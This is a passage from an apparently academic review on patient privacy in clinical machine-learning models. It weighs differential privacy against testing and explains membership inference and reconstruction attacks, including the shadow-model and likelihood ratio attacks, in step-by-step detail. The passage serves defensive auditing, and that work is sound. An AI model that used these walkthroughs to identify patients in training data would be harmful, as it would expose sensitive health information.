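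They believe patients worry more about reconstruction, in which an attacker recovers a record from the model without already having it. An image contains millions of bits, so reconstructing one requires extracting far more information than a yes or no, and much less noise is enough to prevent it. The harm could be serious because someone who reconstructs a head scan can recover the outline of the patient's face and match it to public photographs, even if the hospital had removed the name.

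In their experiments on medical images, an epsilon of a billion stopped the reconstruction attacks they tried, with little or no loss of accuracy. They conclude that using no differential privacy is "negligent". They also warn that future attacks may be more successful, and say that a hospital that must prevent membership inference still needs a stricter budget. They offer the loose budget as a compromise for hospitals that would otherwise add no noise, and suspect that fear of losing accuracy is one reason so few medical projects add any.

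Ziller and colleagues also expect formal protection to make patients more willing to share their data. Datasets would then grow, so the noise would reduce accuracy less. This is speculative, and an epsilon of a billion seems unlikely to reassure a patient who understood what it meant.

### The case for testing first

The arguments for testing first come from several groups that work on different problems, and none of them rejects differential privacy.

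Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, distinguish harmful memorization from useful generalization. A model should predict tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but not for a 36-year-old with only high blood pressure and knee pain just because that patient had the disease in the training data. To check for memorization, testers can change the patient's age or another identifying detail and leave the rest of the record unchanged. If the prediction then disappears, the model may have memorized the patient.

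They also argue that some leaks do more harm than others. Revealing a low white blood cell count is much less serious than revealing that someone has HIV. They propose testing models before release and then protecting the patients whom the tests flag, for example by adding safeguards or retraining.

DP-SGD can't make these distinctions, because it applies the same clipping limit and noise to every patient. If only three patients in the training data had a rare drug reaction, the noise may hide the reaction along with the patients. The loss of accuracy also affects everyone the model later serves, while the attack DP-SGD guards against may never happen. In *Federated learning for privacy-preserving ophthalmic artificial intelligence*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to report this loss rather than assume that differential privacy is "clinically neutral".

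Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022), in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*, built the distinction between memorization and general knowledge into a testing toolkit for health data. One of its attacks takes a record with a missing value, tries every possible value, and picks the one that makes the model most confident. Some guesses will be right simply because the model has learned some medicine. The toolkit therefore compares patients in the training data with patients outside it:

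$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\text{share of training records guessed correctly}}{\text{share of test records guessed correctly}}$$

Smith and colleagues count a leak only when the attack succeeds more often for training patients than for other patients, which puts the ratio of the two success rates above 1. If the attack guesses smoking status correctly for 30% of both groups, the ratio is 1 and the model has only learned a general pattern. If it guesses correctly for 45% of the training patients and 30% of the others, the ratio is 1.5.

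### Keeping the model in place

A unit can also avoid releasing the weights. GRAIMATTER, a British project on models trained in secure research facilities, describes one way to do this in *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022). The model stays on a server, where users send in a patient's values and get back a prediction. Users never see the weights, and the server can be monitored for suspicious activity, such as many almost identical queries.

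Ritchie and colleagues suggest allowing only highly trusted researchers to train such models, or having independent reviewers check the code and the model before release, which is feasible because releases are rare. They also note that Ritchie once argued that researchers should withhold at least one coefficient from every published regression, to rule out all theoretical attacks, but later decided this was unnecessary because the practical risk was negligible.

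Query access doesn't suit much of what receiving units want to do, because they can't fine-tune a model without its weights. They can use the model as it is or change the cut-off for raising an alarm, which requires only the model's scores. Each query also sends a patient's data to the server, although the point of transferring weights was to avoid moving patient data. Sending that data could be acceptable within a single hospital, where both units may already work under the same privacy rules.

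### Secure aggregation

In federated learning, secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the sites' updates without seeing any single update. One way to do this is with random masks. Suppose units A, B and C want to add up 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 12 for A and B, 7 for B and C, and 3 for A and C, the units could send:

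- A: 0.4 + 12 + 3 = 15.4
- B: −0.1 − 12 + 7 = −5.1
- C: 0.3 − 7 − 3 = −9.7

The masks cancel, so the total is 0.6, the same as without them. Real systems choose the masks so that no one can learn anything from a masked number alone. Wei and colleagues call secure aggregation a "practical baseline" for federated learning in eye care, and see differential privacy as especially relevant where a project needs explicit privacy accounting.

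Scheibner, Raisaro and colleagues (2021), in *Revolutionizing Medical Data Sharing Using Advanced Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, defend a related method, multiparty homomorphic encryption, on legal and clinical grounds. They object that when every hospital adds enough noise to protect its own patients, the combined result is often too distorted to be reliable. Their preferred method instead allows calculations on encrypted numbers. Each hospital holds a fragment of the key, and nobody can decrypt anything unless all of them agree. They argue that data processed this way count as anonymous under the GDPR, although the hospitals still need an agreement on who is responsible for what.

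Froelicher, Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues (2021), in *Truly privacy-preserving federated analytics for precision medicine with multiparty homomorphic encryption*, built such a system. When the records of a published cancer study were split among three data holders, the system reproduced the study's survival curves exactly. They say that existing methods for adding noise to shared updates often need "prohibitive amounts of noise", and that there is no consensus on which privacy budget gives acceptable protection.

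Both groups accept that someone could still attack the final result after decryption, and that it may need some noise. Encryption protects the updates on their way to the server, but a receiving unit needs readable weights to fine-tune the model. In a single transfer there is only one set of weights, so there is no sum to hide it in. If only two units take part, each can subtract its own update from the total and recover the other's.

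Secure aggregation is therefore more useful alongside noise than in place of it. Because the server sees only the sum, five hospitals could each add a fifth of the noise variance that a trusted server would need, provided they don't tell each other what they know about their own noise. This avoids the extra noise that accumulates when each hospital protects its update separately. Ziller and colleagues also recommend combining federated learning, secure aggregation and differential privacy.

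### How the views answer one another

Supporters of a formal guarantee can reply to Ziller and colleagues that membership itself is sometimes sensitive, as with the model trained only on patients with depression or, in Scheibner and colleagues' example, a study of people with HIV. An attacker who holds only part of a person's record can still learn something damaging from whether that person is in the data. GRAIMATTER treats membership as the key risk because an attacker who knows someone is in the data can then infer more about them. Ziller and colleagues' argument is stronger for a general intensive care unit, where membership reveals little more than a hospital stay.

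The weakness of tests is that they can underestimate leakage. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) re-examined five defences that offer no formal guarantee. It found that earlier evaluations had underestimated the leakage by an order of magnitude, partly because they used weak attacks and partly because they didn't measure the risk to the most vulnerable records. A unit could test its model, find nothing alarming, and still expose its most unusual patients. Smith and colleagues recognise this problem and include a worst-case attack, in which the attacker knows which patients were in the training data. But that attack uses only the model's outputs, and a receiving unit also has the weights.

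Supporters of a loose budget can cite the same study. None of the five defences could compete with well-tuned DP-SGD, even when DP-SGD kept high accuracy and its formal guarantee was meaningless. This is a good reason to add a little noise by default instead of waiting for a test to show harm. It isn't an argument against keeping the model on a server, since the five defences were meant to protect the model itself. Ziller and colleagues reply to those who insist on a strict budget that a very high budget is better than no privacy protection, if a hospital would otherwise use none.

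Those who would test first can answer that a stated privacy budget doesn't replace testing. GRAIMATTER says models built with differential privacy still need tests, although they are more likely to pass. A unit might have used the wrong noise formula or shared its random seed, and its reported epsilon would not reveal the mistake.

Their reply to Ziller and colleagues is harder to rebut. At an epsilon of a billion, the mathematical guarantee rules out almost nothing, so the only evidence of protection is that simulated attacks failed. Although a very loose budget uses the same algorithm as a strict one, it is therefore another defence that depends on testing, and it may still be the best of that kind.

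### The facts in dispute

Better evidence could settle a good part of this disagreement, for example on how much clinical models leak to someone who has the weights. Tonekaboni and colleagues designed their tests for users who can only send prompts, so a model that passes could still leak more to a receiving unit. If ordinary models reveal almost nothing about individuals even to someone with the weights, adding noise to all of them is hard to justify.

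The case for a loose privacy budget depends on whether it also stops stronger attacks and how much it protects against membership inference. If it stops only the reconstruction attacks researchers have tried so far, it is a poor basis for releasing weights that cannot be withdrawn once shared.

Accuracy matters to all three positions. If a moderate privacy budget reduces accuracy very little, a formal guarantee is the obvious choice. If it makes the model miss many more sick patients, the case for testing and access control is much stronger. The average loss of accuracy isn't enough to decide this, because the noise may reduce accuracy most for small groups of patients, such as the very old or those with rare conditions.

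Ziller et al. and Tayebi Arasteh et al. both calculated their privacy budgets per image rather than per patient, and both acknowledge that one patient can contribute several images. If epsilon is 1 per image, the epsilon for a patient with 20 images may be about 20, which is a much weaker guarantee.

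## What an attacker can learn from a clinical model

Researchers usually measure how much a model leaks by attacking it themselves. The standard attack is membership inference. Training shrinks a model's errors on the training patients, so those errors tend to be smaller than its errors on other people. An attacker who holds a patient's record can run it through the model and treat a small error as evidence that the patient was in the training data.

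### Three attacks of increasing strength

The usual measure of error is the loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to what happened to the patient. The loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 1.20 for a probability of 0.3. In the simplest attack, the attacker picks a threshold and guesses that every patient with a loss below it was in the training data.

A model may give a healthy 30-year-old a 0.99 chance of surviving a minor operation whether or not that patient was in its training data, so a threshold on the model's confidence mostly picks out patients who are easy to predict. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) tested a threshold attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The attack's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random member of the training data above a random non-member,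 was 0.60. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of non-members, however, it flagged only 0.1% of members, which is no better than guessing.

A stronger attack uses shadow models, which imitate the target model. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) describes an attacker who trains several of these models on data they control. The attacker knows which patients were in each shadow model's training data, so they can train a classifier to distinguish predictions for those patients from predictions for everyone else. They then apply the classifier to the target model's predictions. This replaces a guessed threshold with a learned rule, but the attacker still uses the same rule for patients whose outcomes are easy to predict and those whose outcomes are hard to predict.

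The likelihood ratio attack builds a separate test for each patient:

1. The attacker trains many shadow models, about half of them with the patient's record and half without it.
2. The attacker runs the record through every shadow model, notes the probability $p$ of the true outcome and converts it to a score, $s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. These scores roughly follow a normal curve.
3. The attacker fits one curve to the scores from models trained with the patient ("in") and another to the scores from models trained without the patient ("out").
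4. The attacker computes the target model's score for the patient and compares the heights of the two curves at that point:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the scores in each group.

For an unusual patient, the "out" models might typically give the true outcome a probability of 0.3 and the "in" models 0.9, with a standard deviation of 1 for both sets of scores. If the target model gives 0.9, the ratio is about 100, which is strong evidence of membership. For an easy patient, the typical probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.96. If the target model gives 0.96, the ratio is 1.03, which is almost no evidence. The threshold attack would rank the easy patient as more likely to be a member, because 0.96 is higher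 than 0.9.

Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, found that the likelihood ratio attack mostly identifies records like the unusual patient's, which the model would have predicted badly without training on them and whose loss fell with training. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, Jebreel and Sánchez identified 10.3% of members with this attack while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of non-members.

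The attack requires training tens to hundreds of shadow models, each of which takes as much computation as the original. That is a serious obstacle with a large language model, but a clinical network with 52,000 weights can be trained hundreds of times with little computation. The skill required is also falling. Eniolade gave AI agents a written specification for a security audit of clinical models, including a shadow-model attack. Half of the tasks used data on deaths in intensive care. Agents running on the language models GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed all 18 of their runs, at a total cost of about $8 and $12 respectively. However, they worked from pseudocode, and the attack was the basic shadow-model version.

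### What holding the weights adds

An attacker who can only send queries has black-box access. A receiving unit holds the weights, so it has white-box access and can attack the model as often as it likes. It is less clear whether having the weights also makes each guess more accurate.

*White-box vs Black-box* argued in 2019 that an attacker who has a model's weights can't determine whether a record was in the training data any better than one who can only query the model. It derived the best possible attack under simplifying assumptions and found that the attack depends on the model only through the loss, which an attacker can get from queries. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, showed that one of these assumptions doesn't fit ordinary gradient descent. It assumes that the chance of ending up with particular weights depends only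 on the training loss. With the step sizes used in practice, the chance also depends on how sharply the loss curves around the final weights. The best attack therefore needs the weights, along with settings such as the step size.

Suri and colleagues built an attack on this result. It estimates how far, and in which direction, one record would push the final weights, and compares this with the push from the other records. The calculation uses the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the loss. They compared their attack with the likelihood ratio attack at a threshold that flags 1% of non-members:

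| Data | Members caught with queries | Members caught with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase records | 4.70% | 13.69% |
| Handwritten digits | 2.77% | 2.61% |
| Clothing images | 2.98% | 4.06% |

The gain was large only for the purchase records, but these are tables of features, so they resemble hospital records more than the images do. The attacker has to know every other record in the training data, and Suri and colleagues report that the attack gets much worse without this knowledge. Part of the gain could come from the extra knowledge rather than from the weights. To check, they gave the same knowledge to a query-only attack on a smaller version of the purchase data. That attack reached an AUROC of 0.737, while theirs reached 0.791.

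A receiving unit would rarely know all the other training records, but a sending unit does, so this attack is more useful for auditing a model before release than for attacking it afterwards. *Stolen Memories* (2019) points out that a defender can use white-box attacks to get a more conservative estimate of the threat. The full Hessian for a network with 52,000 weights would have 2.7 billion entries, but an approximation that avoids building it did almost exactly as well in Suri and colleagues' tests.

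The best evidence on this point for medical models is an older study, *Membership Inference Attacks on Deep Regression Models for Neuroimaging* (2021), in which Gupta, Stripelis and colleagues attacked two networks that estimate a person's age from a brain scan. Both networks had learned from 7,312 scans of healthy volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British research collection. The attackers trained a classifier to distinguish 1,500 scans they knew were in the training data from 1,500 they knew were not. Half of the test scans came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

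| What the attacker uses | 3D network | Slice-based network |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the prediction error | 59.9% | 74.1% |
| Prediction and true age | 76.5% | 81.7% |
| Size of the gradients (needs weights) | 72.6% | 78.3% |
| Prediction, true age and gradients (needs weights) | 78.1% | 83.0% |

The weights added less than two percentage points to what the attacker could get from the prediction and true age. Most of the leak came from overfitting, where a model fits its training data much better than new data. The 3D network's average error was 1.39 years on training scans and 3.13 years on new ones. The slice-based network was more overfitted, with errors of 0.77 and 2.88 years, and leaked more. An attacker would rarely have 1,500 confirmed members of the training set, except in federated learning, where every site can use its own patients to develop the attack.

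### Comparing weights before and after training

Anyone who has a model's weights from before and after a site trained it can compute the difference, which comes only from that site's training. In federated learning, the server has both sets of weights for every site in every round. Receiving units can have both too. For example, if a unit fine-tunes the Alberta weights that Mutnuri and colleagues published and passes on the result, anyone who receives the new weights can download the originals.

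Two studies suggest that an attacker can learn a lot by comparing a model from before and after an update. *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (2019) found that comparing two versions of a language model revealed substantially more about the added or removed text than a single version did, and sometimes exposed whole sentences. This worked even when the change was as small as 0.0001% of the original dataset. Mixing harmless data into the update was not a reliable defence, and fine-tuned models had the same problem. Training with differential privacy reduced the leak but made the models less useful.

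*Information Leakage from Data Updates in Machine Learning Models* (2023) tested simpler models, including logistic regression, on two tables of data. The same people stayed in the training data, but some of their values changed. In a hospital, such a change might be a new diagnosis. By comparing the confidence of the models trained before and after the change, an attacker could infer which records had changed and what the new values were. The attacker could only query the models, so a receiver with both sets of weights could do at least as well.

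Gupta and colleagues tested the risk of repeatedly sharing a model by simulating eight sites that trained a brain-age model together. Each site attacked the other seven, using the shared models from the last five rounds and its own scans as known members of the training data. When the sites had similar numbers of scans and similar ages, all 56 attacks beat guessing, and those on the 3D model averaged 60% accuracy. When both differed, only 25 of the 56 did. Those 25 averaged 64%, and some reached 80%. Hospital units can differ a great deal, so a unit may often struggle to attack another with a classifier trained on its own patients. The risk rose as training continued, which is a reason to limit the number of rounds.

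Attackers may also be able to reconstruct parts of the training data. Updates based on only a few patients are generally the riskiest because they average over so little data. Large generative models can also reproduce fragments of their training data when prompted in the right way. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) says it is reasonable to assume that models trained on brain recordings will memorize too. It also warns that companies selling such recordings would give attackers more records to test for membership in the training data.

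### Six tests of a health record model

Tonekaboni and colleagues ran the most varied tests of a model trained on hospital records. They tested EHRMamba2, a foundation model (a large general model that others can adapt to many tasks). EHRMamba2 was trained on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. It takes the start of a patient's record, as a series of codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results, and generates a continuation.

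In the first test, researchers prompted the model with parts of the records of 3,000 training patients and compared the next 100 codes it generated with those in the real records. Longer prompts produced closer matches, but the closest matches consisted mostly of routine laboratory tests with normal results.

The second test looked for sensitive diagnoses. Tonekaboni and colleagues removed all codes directly related to the condition from the prompt, then let the model continue the record many times. The table gives the AUROC for predicting the diagnosis and, in brackets, the number of prompts for which the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the continuations.

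| Prompt | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 0.548 (0) | 0.622 (0) | 0.604 (0) |
| First 10 codes | 0.672 (6) | 0.706 (49) | 0.669 (8) |
| First 20 codes | 0.697 (8) | 0.719 (41) | 0.681 (11) |
| First 50 codes | 0.742 (23) | 0.751 (162) | 0.724 (202) |

An attacker who knows only a patient's age would learn very little. An attacker who knows 50 codes would learn more, though still not about most patients. The 202 predictions of a mental health diagnosis were right 72% of the time but identified only 11% of the patients who had one.

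It is unclear how much of this is memorization, because a good doctor would also guess better after reading more of a record. The table can't separate memorization from inference because it has no matching figures for patients outside the training data. In one case, the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell. Tonekaboni and colleagues regard this as sound reasoning. In another, the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations for a 48-year-old who came to the emergency department with a history of falls. They count this as a failure because the prompt had no clear sign of the condition, although falls are common among heavy drinkers.

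Such cases were checked by changing the patient's age. For one patient with hepatitis C and another with alcohol abuse, the model made similar predictions at nearby ages, which suggests it was using general patterns. It was less likely to predict alcohol abuse at older ages, but that could also be a general pattern.

Another test used a separate classifier to look for sensitive diagnoses in the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a patient's record inside the model. The classifier did no better than chance, but it may have been too weak to find them. The same model could predict these diagnoses fairly well from 50 codes, so its embeddings should have contained some useful medical information.

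The membership test used 10,000 records from the training and test groups, with 1,024 tokens (the units into which a record is split for the model) from each. It scored each record by the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability. Training records scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test is similar to the threshold attack. It used no shadow models and did not adjust for how predictable each patient is, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would withstand a likelihood ratio attack.

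The last test concerned patients who are easy to single out. Tonekaboni and colleagues prompted the model with an age and a diagnosis or procedure that occurred only once in the training data. Two prompts gave high probabilities of a sensitive condition, but the codes in those prompts, for sedative dependence and a mild manic episode, almost revealed the condition already. Tonekaboni and colleagues also recommend separate checks for patients over 85, who make up about 5% of the dataset and are easier to identify.

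### An attack on a clinical language model

Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, attacked Llemr, a language model that answers questions about patients' records and was also trained on MIMIC-IV. They ranked 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 from its held-out data by loss. The average loss was 1.96 for the training pairs and 2.22 for the held-out pairs.

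The attack's AUROC was 0.539. At a threshold that flagged 1% of non-members, it caught 1.46% of members. The researchers then had another language model rephrase the questions and answers, since a real attacker is unlikely to have the exact training text. The attack did about as well with the rephrased pairs, catching 1.59% of members at the same threshold, so it did not depend on having the exact wording.

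Out of 20,000 pairs, the original attack would flag 146 members and 100 non-members. If only a tenth of the pairs an attacker tested were members, about 14% of the pairs it flagged would be members. The attack is weak, but it is the simplest kind, and it tests question-and-answer pairs instead of patients. An attacker with several pairs about the same patient could combine the evidence.

Nemecek and colleagues also cite Jagannatha and colleagues, who measured leakage of up to 7% in some models trained on clinical notes. Smaller models tended to leak less than larger ones that generate text.

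### Leakage and the number of patients

Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, measured how leakage changes with dataset size. They took image networks pretrained on public photographs and fine-tuned them on several other datasets, including one of microscope images of lymph node tissue with and without cancer. They then ran the likelihood ratio attack on the networks with 256 shadow models.

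If $S$ is the number of training examples per class, their theory predicts that the attack's advantage over guessing shrinks with its square root:

$$\text{true positive rate} - \text{false positive rate} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{S}}$$

The true positive rate is the share of members that the attack correctly identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Four times as many examples should halve the advantage. The experimental results broadly matched this, except that for the most exposed tissue image, the advantage fell so slowly that halving it would take about 13 times as many examples.

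Tobaben and colleagues extrapolated from their results to estimate how many examples per class would reduce leakage to the level an epsilon of 1 permits. They estimated 19,000 for the average record at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and about 7 million for the most exposed record, even at a looser false positive rate of 10%. No single hospital unit has close to 7 million examples per class.

Clinical outcomes are often rare, which leaves even fewer examples in those classes. A unit with 500 patients and a 10% death rate has only 50 examples of death. If the pattern holds for hospital records, the patients who died would be more exposed than the survivors.

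Fine-tuning helps protect the patients whose data a unit uses for it. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, Jebreel and Sánchez reduced the share of training-set members that an attacker could identify from 10.3% to 2.7% with standard measures against overfitting, such as randomly altering the images during training. Also starting from pretrained weights reduced it to 0.5%, and the model became more accurate. In a weight transfer, this protects the receiving unit's patients. The sending unit often trains from scratch, which Tobaben and colleagues expect to leak more.

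### Risk to individual patients

In June 2026, Moritz Knolle and colleagues published an audit in the journal *Nature* that measured the risk to each patient separately. They attacked models based on seven established clinical datasets, which included medical images, electrocardiograms and electronic health records. The Technical University of Munich, where Knolle works, reports in *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026) that the attacks failed for a large proportion of the datasets but linked some patients to the models with almost 100% certainty.

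An average can hide such patients. In the Llemr test, a true positive rate of 1.46% could mean that every pair was slightly exposed, or that an attacker would always catch 46 of the 10,000 pairs and could only guess about the rest. Aerni and colleagues found a real case of this with ordinary images. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, their attack caught 4% of members on average but one particular record 99.9% of the time.

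The patients most at risk came from groups with few people in the training data. Nature Asia's *Health sciences* (2026) lists people with rare diseases, members of racial minorities, people of less common socioeconomic status and people of the gender less common in the dataset. Ntumba, writing for Imperial College London, adds that how the data were collected can also make a group distinct, and that the number of patients at high risk grew as models became larger and more complex. The three statements show that some patients were at near-certain risk but don't include how many.

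These findings weaken the reassuring results from EHRMamba2 and Llemr. The membership tests on both models reported averages and didn't use shadow models, so they would probably have missed a small number of highly exposed patients. It is not known whether either model has such patients.

### What the attacker must already know

Georg Kaissis, one of the audit's senior authors, told TUM that an attacker needs access to the model, the data point in question, and computers running models based on the same type of data. The attacker could get the data point through a cyberattack, but Ziller and colleagues doubted that someone who already has it would bother to attack the model.

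Kaissis and his colleagues reply with an example of how a record's presence in the training data can be sensitive even when the record itself is harmless. A routine blood test doesn't reveal whether someone has cancer. But if that test was used to train a model that predicts the success of cancer immunotherapy, the person probably has or had cancer. Knolle imagines an insurer learning this years after a patient's recovery and charging a higher premium, without the patient ever finding out why.

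A receiving unit in the same hospital could meet all three conditions more easily than an outsider. It has the weights, probably has similar patients for training shadow models, and may hold records of patients who passed through both units. But staff who can open a patient's chart can already see where that patient has been treated, so they would learn something new from the attack mainly if the hospital restricts access to the other unit's records, as it might for psychiatry. The risk is greater once the weights leave the hospital.

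De-identifying the training data does not always prevent harm. An insurer that has a named patient's blood results can test whether a model trained on them, even if the hospital removed the name, because the insurer already knows whose results they are. If the attacker's copy has no name either, a successful attack reveals that a record was used in training but not whose it was. Tonekaboni and colleagues therefore argue that detecting membership is not always a privacy risk in models trained on de-identified data. They consider it a serious risk when the prompt contains enough information to identify the patient, such as a unique diagnosis.

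De-identification helps more when a model reproduces parts of records, because the attacker has to work out which patients they describe. Even so, a patient who is very old or has a rare diagnosis may be easy to recognise.

### How reliable the attack results are

Published attacks often give the attacker advantages that a real one would lack. Jebreel and Sánchez list several, including badly overfitted target models and thresholds tuned on the target model's own training data. Many tests also assume that half of the candidates are members. This matters because the share of correct flags, called the precision, depends on how common members are:

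$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of members among the candidates, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Jebreel and Sánchez reran the likelihood ratio attack on models protected against overfitting, using only shadow models to set the thresholds. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, average precision was 91% when a tenth of the candidates were members and 67% when one in a hundred were. With pretrained starting weights, it was 71% when a tenth were members. Results varied widely between target models, so an attacker could not tell how reliable a particular flag was.

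*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that a disclosure is a real threat only if it is unequivocal, and that membership inference attacks very rarely produce such a disclosure. On this view, relying on these attacks exaggerates the danger and leads people to give up accuracy needlessly. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) warns that an attack with good average performance is unsuitable for an audit if most of its positive findings are unsupported.

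This is a fair objection to treating a flag as proof, but a flag can cause harm without being certain. An insurer that sets premiums by risk could raise someone's premium based on a flag that is right 67% of the time. Jebreel and Sánchez themselves say that moderate precision doesn't remove the risk, since an attacker could investigate the flagged people further. The TUM statement also describes near-certain success for some patients, which the critics say almost never happens.

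Two runs of the same attack typically have less than 40% of their flagged records in common, according to a comparison of six leading attacks that Jebreel and Sánchez cite. In their own tests, rankings of records by risk were more stable, but still unstable at the very top. This is a problem for Tonekaboni and colleagues' proposal to protect the patients whom tests flag before release, because a second run might have flagged different patients.

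Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, found another reason why attacks can look too successful. Researchers usually draw the training data for all their shadow models from one limited dataset. The models then resemble one another more than they would with fresh data, so the "in" and "out" curves are too narrow and overlap too little. If each shadow model uses half of the dataset, the curves are up to about 30% too narrow. Their simplest correction would lower an attack AUROC for one patient from 0.60 to about 0.57, or from 0.99 to about 0.95. A bias of this size couldn't make a well-protected patient look almost certain to be detected.

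The second problem arises when researchers pool many patients' scores and apply a single threshold. The false positive rate may be right on average but far too high for some patients and too low for others. In Jälkö and colleagues' experiments, this made the average risk look larger than it was, and adjusting each patient's scores before pooling largely solved the problem.

A unit that can't train hundreds of shadow models can start by dividing the model's average loss on new data by its average loss on training data. Jebreel and Sánchez found that the attack's success closely follows this ratio. In their CIFAR-10 tests, it was 71 for the most exposed model and 1.4 for the best protected one. Accuracy would have shown the difference less clearly, because the exposed model was still 94% accurate on new photographs. Dodd and colleagues instead estimate the risk from the shape of the two loss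 distributions, also without shadow models. Either check can identify a badly overfitted model before it leaves the unit, but both describe the model as a whole and can miss the few patients who are most exposed.

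## How large a privacy budget still protects a patient

Differential privacy's guarantee applies to everyone in the training data, including the most exposed patients. How much it protects them depends on epsilon and on what the attacker is trying to learn.

### The limit on membership inference

Every membership inference attack sorts the possible weights into two groups: those for which the attacker answers "member", and the rest. Let $S$ be the first group. If the unit trained with the patient's data, the chance that the weights fall in $S$ is the attack's true positive rate (TPR). If it trained without them, that chance is the false positive rate (FPR). Putting both into the definition of differential privacy gives

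$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \text{FPR} + \delta$$

If an attack wrongly flags 1% of non-members, and we ignore delta, which is tiny, the attack can catch at most 2.7% of members at an epsilon of 1 and 20% at an epsilon of 3. At an epsilon of about 4.6, $e^{\varepsilon}$ reaches 100 and the limit reaches 100%, so from that point up, this form of the bound no longer limits the attack.

Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that an applicant was in the training data, and a membership inference attack then flags the applicant. If delta is zero, the flag can raise that chance to at most 23% at an epsilon of 1 and at most 69% at an epsilon of 3.

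The definition also holds with the two datasets swapped. Applying it to the answer "non-member" gives a second limit:

$$\text{TPR} \le 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}(1 - \delta - \text{FPR})$$

In this case the attack never identifies 100% of members, but at an epsilon of 5 it still identifies 99.3%, so patients have little protection.

Both limits describe the worst case. They have to hold for any patient, including one whose gradient reaches the clipping threshold at every step, and for any attack, even by someone who has the patient's exact record and every other record in the training data. A real attacker usually knows much less, and most patients affect the weights less.

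Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) explain in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* that the first limit can also be used to disprove a claimed epsilon. If a unit claims an epsilon of 3 and an attack reliably identifies 30% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, the claim is false. Such errors are common. Cebere and colleagues examined the internal workings of 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations that undermined the stated guarantees.

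### What the full curve adds

A single pair of epsilon and delta describes a training run only roughly. The same run also satisfies other pairs, in which a smaller epsilon comes with a larger delta. These pairs trace a trade-off curve, which gives the lowest share of training-set members that an attacker can miss at each false positive rate.

The curve has an exact formula when a unit adds Gaussian noise once, to a sum that includes every patient. With $\sigma$ as the noise multiplier and $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution,

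$$\text{TPR} \le \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR}) + \frac{1}{\sigma}\right)$$

The table compares the two kinds of limit at a false positive rate of 1%, with a delta of 0.00001.

| Epsilon | Sigma | Limit from epsilon and delta | Limit from the full curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.73 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 1.39 | 20.1% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 0.89 | 99.3% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 0.50 | Almost 100% | 37.2% |

The noise in each row is the same for both limits. At an epsilon of 10, an attack could catch nearly every member under the limit from the single pair, but at most 37% under the limit from the full curve. That is still a serious leak, but it is far from leaving patients with no protection.

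DP-SGD with random batches has no simple formula for its privacy curve, but modern privacy accountants can compute it. A receiving unit that knows only epsilon and delta can't recover the curve, so the sending unit should also state its noise multiplier, sampling rate and number of steps.

### Loose budgets and medical images

Ziller and colleagues, who argue for a very loose budget, tested how accuracy and reconstruction risk change with epsilon on three datasets. RadImageNet has more than 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images in 165 classes. HAM10000 has 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, which they divided into lesions that need immediate treatment (1,954) and lesions that don't. MSD Liver has only 131 CT scans, in which the model must outline the liver and any tumour.

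They considered three attackers:

- The worst-case attacker already has the target image and can use it in the attack.
- The relaxed attacker doesn't have the image, but has a reconstruction method that either works perfectly or fails, and only has to decide which has happened.
- The realistic attacker knows the size of the images but not their content. This attacker runs the server in a federated network and can choose the network's design and training settings.

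For the first two, Ziller and colleagues calculated upper limits on the share of images an attacker could reconstruct. For the third, they ran published attacks and counted an image as reconstructed if its structural similarity to the original exceeded 80%. Structural similarity is a standard measure of how alike two images are.

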